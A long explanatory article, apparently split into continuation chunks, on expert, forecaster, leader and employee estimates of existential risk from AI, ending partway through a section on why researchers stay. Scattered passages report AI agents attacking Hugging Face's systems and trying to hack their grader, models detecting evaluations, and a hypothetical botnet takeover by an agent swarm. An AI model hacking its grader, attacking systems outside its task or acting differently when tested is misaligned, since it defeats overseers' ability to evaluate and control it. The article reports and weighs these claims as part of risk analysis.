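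Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. People who thought the risk was more serious wanted to wait longer, and the correlation was strong. The published tables from AI Impacts do not show whether worried researchers want a slower pace, so even a small study is informative here. This one suggests that belief about the risk influences what people want, at least among those who answered Field's email, but it does not show whether the belief affects what they do at work.

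The nine statements came from earlier interviews by Vael Gates. In March 2022 Gates talked with around 100 AI experts, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Field transcribed 42 of these conversations, used a language model to extract the objections, and turned the most common ones into statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Long interviews are better than questionnaires at bringing out people's reasons for their views, but they can't reliably show how many researchers hold each view. Gates also found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical writing. This fits Field's result that the excerpt by Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, got the best ratings of the four readings.

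### People who work on the risks

The highest estimates come from people who work on the danger professionally. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked the leaders and thinkers due to attend to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

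People who thought the risk negligible were unlikely to choose this work or be invited to the meeting. One critic of the survey estimated that the attendees represent about 30% of current thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The median therefore can't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general. The survey does show that specialists who agree the problem is worth a career still disagree widely about its size.

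The question also covers extinction or disempowerment from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered disease, although AI was probably the main concern of most respondents. They did not all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future need not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

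*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also surveyed specialists. Its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more in 18 areas of AI risk, but the threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction. The research team first set the financial part of the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage each year.

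This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. They gave 16.6% to competition between developers or states, and 7% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. On the same assumption, their estimate for misalignment, the area closest to a loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%.

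A Delphi study is good at removing disagreements that come from misunderstanding, but it can't correct for a panel that was more worried than other experts to begin with. Volunteers could nominate themselves, and each person rated only the areas they knew, where they may have been especially worried. The research team also warns against combining the probabilities, because nobody estimated the joint probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. For comparison, the team mentions earlier forecasting tournaments, where participants gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe that killed about 800 million people by 2030.

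### Forecasts of a death toll

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Of the 277 experts in LEAP (2025), a report on an earlier round, 63 were computer scientists and 57 were industry professionals. The other 157, more than half, were economists and researchers at policy institutes. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

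The median expert put this at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The Greek news site Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article on the survey, reports an expert median of 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the three dates. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that are resolved within months or a few years. Whether their accuracy extends to a new technology over 75 years is unknown.

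A death toll is easier to interpret than "severe disempowerment", but it covers different futures. It includes a disaster that kills a billion people but lets humanity recover, and excludes permanent machine control that everyone survives. Readers therefore can't convert these figures into a p(doom), or even say which of the two should be higher.

The panel also considered a slow and a rapid scenario for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to governments and society having less time to adapt when progress is fast.

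Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. For a developer who expects the rapid scenario, the experts' 10% is a better comparison than their 5%.

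### How much comes from the people and how much from the question

The table compares the main figures. The panel's figures are its forecasts for 2050, because the institute asked about two very different sizes of disaster by that year.

| Group | Question | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, AI Impacts (2023) | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
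| Authors of AI papers, O'Donovan and colleagues (2024) | The one thing that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI experts, Field (2025) | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk (2026) | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI risk specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | Probability by 2030 of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 risks |
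| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | Probability by 2050 that AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | Median 2% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 0.88% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | Probability by 2050 of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Median 62% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 70% |

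The UCL and Field figures are shares of people, and the rest are probabilities. A statement such as "3% of researchers fear extinction, but safety leaders say 25%" mixes the two measures.

Among the probability estimates, the panel's show most clearly how much the answer depends on the question, because the same experts answered both versions in the same weeks. Their median was 62% for an event with 50 deaths, about thirty times their median of 2% for one that kills a tenth of humanity. The difference between experts and superforecasters answering the same question was much smaller. The experts' median for the larger disaster was between two and three times the superforecasters', depending on the date, and the superforecasters gave the higher figure for the smaller disaster.

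Who is asked matters much more when respondents are picked for their opinions. For its earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, a ratio of nearly 170. This shows how far apart informed people can be, but it does not measure the gap between typical experts and typical forecasters. Self-selection, a milder effect, probably explains most of the gap between the safety leaders and the published researchers. Both groups were asked about extinction or disempowerment, and the leaders' median was two and a half times the 10% that AI Impacts found in its 2024 wave, although including causes other than AI must have raised the leaders' figure somewhat.

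Disagreement within a group can be as large as any of these differences. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in what appears to be the same 2024 wave put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that better definitions would not remove the disagreement. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

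Nobody has asked all of these groups the same question, so the effect of the respondents can't be separated exactly from the effect of the question. As a rough estimate, the severity of the outcome and the date specified in the question account for most of the difference between the published medians, and the choice of respondents accounts for most of the rest when they work on existential risk professionally.

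No one appears to have published a survey in which the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as a group, give a probability of existential catastrophe. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI, but that group covers far more than frontier developers. Evidence about what frontier staff believe comes instead from individuals who chose to speak.

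## What company leaders and joint statements say

The people who decide whether to release AI models have talked publicly about catastrophe for more than ten years. In June 2015, Sam Altman told a technology conference that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", but there would be great companies in the meantime. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. The remark sounds more like a dark joke, though people still quote it as a confession. In a more sober blog post early that year, he ranked AI above other threats to humanity, which does not mean he expected the world to end.

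### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and his chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, did not sign.

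The centre kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign. It is therefore good evidence only that the heads of the three best-known frontier developers were willing to name extinction as a possible result of their industry's work.

The 2023 Center for AI Safety statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, is poor evidence of how likely its signatories thought extinction was. Someone who put the chance at 50% could sign it, but so could someone who put it at 0.1%, since a 0.1% chance that eight billion people die is, on average, eight million deaths, which many people would think enough to justify a global priority. The signatories also did not promise to slow down or ask anyone else to, so a company head could sign the statement and continue approving releases without breaking any commitment made in it.

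### What the leaders' numbers refer to

Most of the leaders' own estimates come from interviews and podcasts. The table lists the best-known ones, with the outcome and time span if the speaker specified them.

| Speaker | Date | Outcome and time span | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | May 2011 | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI | Maybe 5%, maybe 50% |
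| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse or conflict; no time span | 10–25% |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | P(doom), undefined | Above zero, no figure |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI ends humanity; no time span | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | June 2024 | Existential threat; no time span | Over 50% on his own reasoning, 10–20% after allowing for other people's views |
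| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | Human extinction within thirty years | 10–20% |
| Benjamin Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | July 2025 | An existential or otherwise extremely bad outcome; no time span | 0–10% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly"; no time span | 25% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | P(doom), undefined | "Big enough to take seriously" |

Only two of these nine answers, Legg's and Hinton's second, have both a definite outcome and a time span. Repetition has distorted Amodei's figures the most. Neither of his answers was about extinction alone, though people often say he gives a 25% chance of human extinction. His 2023 range combines accidents, misuse, war and a society that can't cope, and it includes disasters that most people would survive. His 2025 phrase is even vaguer. One widely copied online list gives the 2023 range with the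 date of the 2025 remark.

The same list dates Legg's answer to May 2025, fourteen years too late. It also records an estimate of "10–90%" for Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. In the 2022 essay behind that entry, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%, assuming very powerful AI arrived soon. He gave those limits to describe how unsure people should be, but the list presents them as his own forecast.

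Musk's figure matches Hinton's because Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton, so the two are not independent judgements. Hinton's answer from June 2024 shows how experts' figures can become similar even when nobody copies. His own reasoning led him to more than 50%, and he then lowered his estimate because some colleagues were less worried. That is a sensible way to forecast, but if many experts do it, their published figures will be closer together than the estimates they reached on their own. Hinton had left Google in May 2023, so his estimates aren't evidence that a company's leaders act against their beliefs.

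Lists of individuals' risk estimates are a bad sample of opinion. Ten of the 39 people on that list, about a quarter, put the risk at 70% or more, and none of the ten leads a frontier developer. In the 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, about a quarter of the researchers put it at 25% or more. Compilers need numbers to quote, and people who give startling ones get asked again. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said only that the risk was worth researching very carefully. The list records this as ">0%", which gives readers almost no information about his view.

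### A letter about pacing

In 2026 the leaders said less about the size of the risk and more about what governments should do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January Amodei published a 38-page essay about a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly. He later signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July.

People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed. The letter had 1,134 signatures at publication, 1,224 a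 day later and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

The letter begins with the hope of a much better future, then turns to the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Its subject is therefore recursive self-improvement, the development that Evan Hubinger fears most. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories want the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. They left open when those means should be used.

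AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter. The day after it was published, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is better evidence of what the companies were willing to say in public than of the signers' personal alarm, since an employee risks very little by signing a text that her employer helped write. A resignation would be stronger evidence of alarm.

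Axios adds that the signatories explicitly accept that no company can slow down alone. Their account of the race dynamic fits the explanation that competition overrides sincere belief, but someone who didn't want to slow down would also find it convenient to say this.

In September Pachocki and Clark, both serving research leaders at AI companies, also co-wrote a paper on the automation of AI research with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Hinton and Bengio are the best-known scientists to have warned about AI from outside the companies.

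### "We must slow the pace"

Days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with the agents' task. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them.

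Nobody was hurt in the July attack, but Amodei's argument is about what the same behaviour would do in a more capable system. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible harm to keep growing after that without the necessary guardrails. A loss of that size would count as a catastrophe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but it is far short of extinction. His estimate of 6 to 12 months is for the botnet, so citing it as a timeline for human extinction misquotes him.

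When an open letter proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers could not have used the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He argues that if slowing down gained even one or two years before models became critically capable, alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk.

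Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check how it trains models and whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this agreement would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that none of these steps means halting training or technical progress.

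Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone else. This is a real gain because evaluators can check whether the company keeps later promises, but their access does not in itself slow anything down. The steps that would slow the company all depend on others. A company that was sincerely afraid but constrained by competition would make this offer, but so might one that wanted credit for caution while giving up little.

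Altman replied that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier, which he said had been a "primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to bring in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg was the exception among the heads of large developers, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together.

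In his fuller answer, Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would protect people from its misuse by customers but would do little about recursive self-improvement, which doesn't require a public launch. Some leaders who say they favour pacing may therefore not mean slower research.

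The other parties to the plan were less supportive. Alberto reports that Donald Trump refused a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI.

In November, Amodei (2026) objected in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to the idea that building AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing or legally required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made a related point in June 2025, saying that if the danger looked high enough, people everywhere would unite to reduce it.

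If Amodei is right, a leader's p(doom) is partly a forecast of his own conduct and that of his rivals. The 25% he gave in 2025 might have been 10% if he had assumed coordinated pacing, or 40% if he had assumed an unchecked race (the 10% and 40% are invented). None of the answers in the table comes with such an assumption. But people who can change a risk won't necessarily do so, and their ability to change it is no reason to stop estimating it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's second essay is at least more specific about the law, and its five principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

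### A warning to investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei wrote these essays. It filed confidentially in June 2026, and in late September Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its technology poses existential risks to humanity.

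In its public filing of 26 October, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems in general pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight. It said the danger would be greatest if the systems were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the passage. The passage gives no probability or date, and because of the "or", its claim would be true even if the risk were catastrophic but not existential.

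US law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe the important risks of buying them, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Lawyers include risks that management may think improbable, because listing them costs almost nothing and omitting one could be very expensive. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

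An interview is a better guide than a prospectus to what Amodei believes, because on a podcast he can name a figure, explain it and respond to a follow-up question. He can also exaggerate or soften his answer for the audience. Many people check each sentence of a prospectus for how a court might later interpret it, so readers can learn what the company did not dare to omit, but not whether Amodei's estimate is 1% or 25%.

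The law evidently left Anthropic some choice about how much to say about risks in its filing. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to them. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares under the same rules in June, used about 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The companies' different businesses and lawyers may explain part of the gap.

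Anthropic's specific admissions are more informative than the famous phrase. In the draft, the company said that models may notice when they are being tested, which significantly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. In the public filing, it said that a model used to build its successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new models. These statements concern the company's own methods and make its shares less attractive, and they are not boilerplate that any business would copy.

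Still, Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down the danger in the filing. Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, he says, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. By his account, Anthropic also says that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that pacing has to apply to the whole industry. If he is right, Anthropic plans to build AI that comes close to meeting one of the conditions in the warning, a high degree of autonomy. David Hsu of the Wharton School similarly told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

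The sale went ahead despite the warning, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, of which some $79 billion was for the company itself before fees. If everyone dies, shares, bonds and cash are equally worthless, so an investor who fears extinction has no financial reason to prefer one to another. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's own shares and bonds. The purchases are therefore not evidence that the buyers dismissed the warning. The share price contains hardly any information about extinction, though it can reflect fears of lawsuits, regulation and smaller accidents.

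### Developers who think the danger is remote

Some leading developers see no conflict in releasing AI because they don't believe it poses a serious existential risk. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and led AI research at Meta for years before leaving to found his own company. Lists usually put his estimate of the risk at under 0.01%, based on his view that an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity.

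LeCun doubts that AI poses an existential risk for three main reasons. He thinks building larger language models won't produce human-level intelligence, because models that learn by predicting text lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that it requires. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He says humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, whereas orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary and don't seek to dominate others. Finally, he expects engineers to make AI safe through many years of gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines.

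LeCun's argument about dominance doesn't address the usual worry, which is that AI systems could resist correction without any wish to rule. The agents that tried to hack their grader in July did not evolve as social animals. LeCun could fairly answer that they caused little damage and that engineers learned from them, which is how he expects safety to improve.

Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. In 2015 he compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Since then he has mainly objected that people who warn of extinction don't describe a concrete way it would happen. He also argues that AI could help against other threats to humanity, such as pandemics, so slowing it down carries safety risks too.

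In 2023 Ng gave OpenAI's GPT-4 access to a pretend command that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans are the biggest cause of them. He varied the request many times, but the model never used the command and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign about climate change. The result is mildly reassuring about GPT-4, but it is limited evidence about systems that act on their own for days. The agents of July 2026 attacked real targets without anyone suggesting it.

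Ng's demand for a concrete mechanism is harder to dismiss. Amodei's botnet example partly answers it by giving a mechanism and a date, but the result is economic damage, and the steps from there to human extinction remain conjecture. Amodei and LeCun agree more than their public positions suggest. Both expect safety to come from building systems, watching them fail and repairing them. LeCun thinks engineers will have time to do this before a failure becomes irreversible. Since the summer of 2026, Amodei has doubted that they will unless the companies slow down.

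## What employees say, and why some leave and others stay

Employees of frontier developers work with models that outsiders have not seen and hear what their colleagues say in private. Some risk money or their careers by talking about what they see and hear. Their testimony is therefore a different kind of evidence from a survey answer or a chief executive's essay. But most employees never testify, so the views of those who choose to may not be typical.

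### Earlier departures and their motives

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people until May 2024, when he resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he evidently still thought some company should be building frontier AI. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a few weeks earlier because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI", asking companies to let staff criticise them and raise concerns without retaliation. The letter listed human extinction among the dangers of AI, but someone could have signed it only to protect free speech at work.

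Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compares the letter to earlier episodes at Meta and Google. Idealistic employees run into obstacles and some go public. The company then dissolves their team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, describes a quieter version in which the company became more siloed and its direction harder to influence, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

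Several people who left in 2026 had motives other than fear of extinction. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter about a world in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June over its contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He gives the contract as his reason for leaving, though readers might connect his resignation to his p(doom) of 25% because of the title of Shapira's interview with him, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Turner also thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

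David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned in the autumn because he thought the company was not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk and thinks OpenAI's culture is inadequate even for more ordinary dangers. Counting safety resignations is therefore a poor way to measure worry about existential risk, because the count would include Robinson and leave out the worried employees who stayed.

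### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon clearly left because of existential risk. He is a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked for three years on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, where he was reportedly a core contributor to GPT-4o, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview summarised in RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”*. He switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he quit, but this did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

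On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said their systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that he called for more coordination between companies and suggested that even a temporary pause on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. He also said he was leaving the industry. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

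Coxon told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force companies to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models in the future. When he called the companies irresponsible, he was therefore judging their decision to race, not reporting specific misconduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also notes that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under but never called it fake. He did report from direct experience that models detect when they are being tested, which he described as a daily fact of working with them. Anthropic told investors much the same in its draft prospectus.

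Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. If he had stayed, his shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic sold stock to the public. He kept the equity he had earned at OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in AI, but he gave up stock that earlier resigners probably had not. Axios points out that researchers who resigned over safety before him, particularly at Google, left after years of work and presumably with vested stock. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right.

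The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Coxon says it was four months, and he had spent years at OpenAI before that. Bremmer still has a point about Anthropic, since four months is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions. But it is long enough to hear what colleagues are afraid of, and colleagues soon confirmed that part of Coxon's account.

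### Evan Hubinger's reply, and others from inside

Hubinger answered within an hour and a half, agreeing with Coxon and giving his estimate of more than 10% within ten years. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to a CNN article on KSL.com, he soon added that the risk from present models is low, citing Anthropic's own Risk Report. The two posts are consistent because the 10% concerns systems that don't exist yet. People who quote only the first post make it sound as if the estimate is about today's chatbots.

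News outlets misreported the estimate. The CNN article changed "more than 10%" to "under 10%". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* shortened the time span from the next ten years to the current decade, which had less than three and a half years left. The Free Press Journal said the estimate assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, but Hubinger's post includes no such condition. If he meant his figure to hold even with stronger regulation, he is more pessimistic than that report suggests.

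Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. He also recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway recursive self-improvement. That engineer was wrong, and access to unreleased models doesn't make anyone a good forecaster. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is stronger evidence than his 10% estimate, because it concerns the present state of work he leads. The statement was also awkward to make because his employer was about to sell shares.

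Other employees responded over the next two days, some stressing that they spoke only for themselves. Samuel Marks wrote that nobody can yet reliably align such systems and that current methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more posts. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

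Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of surviving. Zeteo asks whether he and his colleagues will do so once Anthropic sells its shares. But burning his shares would hardly change the chance of human survival, so keeping them doesn't show that he was lying. Since nobody can take him up on the offer, he gave up nothing by making it, unlike Coxon, who resigned.

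### The frominside.ai interviews

At the end of September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published 12 of the 22 video interviews it had recorded with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the 12 people in the published interviews, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he later founded Palisade.

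Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving compares that chance to a coin toss, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, says developers are "racing each other, kind of blindfolded", and that nobody knows whether the result will be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everyone's death. The table adds estimates from people outside the series.

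| Person | Estimate | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% for human extinction within ten years | At Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% for human extinction, no time span | At Google DeepMind |
| Alex Turner | P(doom) of 25% | Left Google DeepMind over a military contract |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% for human extinction, no time span | At a non-profit, after OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
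| Marcus Williams | 70% for human extinction within ten years without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown | At OpenAI |

Williams, whose job is to monitor AI agents, gives the highest estimate in the table, and he was still at OpenAI when he gave it. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a high estimate doesn't by itself make someone leave, so the reasons people give for staying matter.

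People in the videos also said that the companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Most businesses probably favour the staff who make the product, so this needn't reflect contempt for safety. It would still affect who gets promoted, and therefore who takes part in release decisions. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that conversations with its technical staff are very different from conversations with staff at other companies. But he has also met people there who think they will muddle through because they run things better than their rivals.

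This testimony doesn't show how common such beliefs are. Coxon attributes them to "the people building AI", Turner to "many researchers" and Wang to her peers, but none of them has counted, and people tend to know others who think as they do. Even if everyone Palisade recorded had given 50%, the share of frightened employees at companies with thousands of staff could still be small. Many more people, over 1,300, signed July's letter on pacing AI development, but they weren't asked for a probability. The testimony does show that some people with inside knowledge, including at least one in charge of alignment research, hold these beliefs and will say so publicly under their own names.

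### Reasons for staying, and how the leavers answer them

Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. He also says the companies won't stop building these systems just because he leaves. This second reason for staying applies to anyone at a frontier developer, while the first applies only to people whose work makes AI safer.

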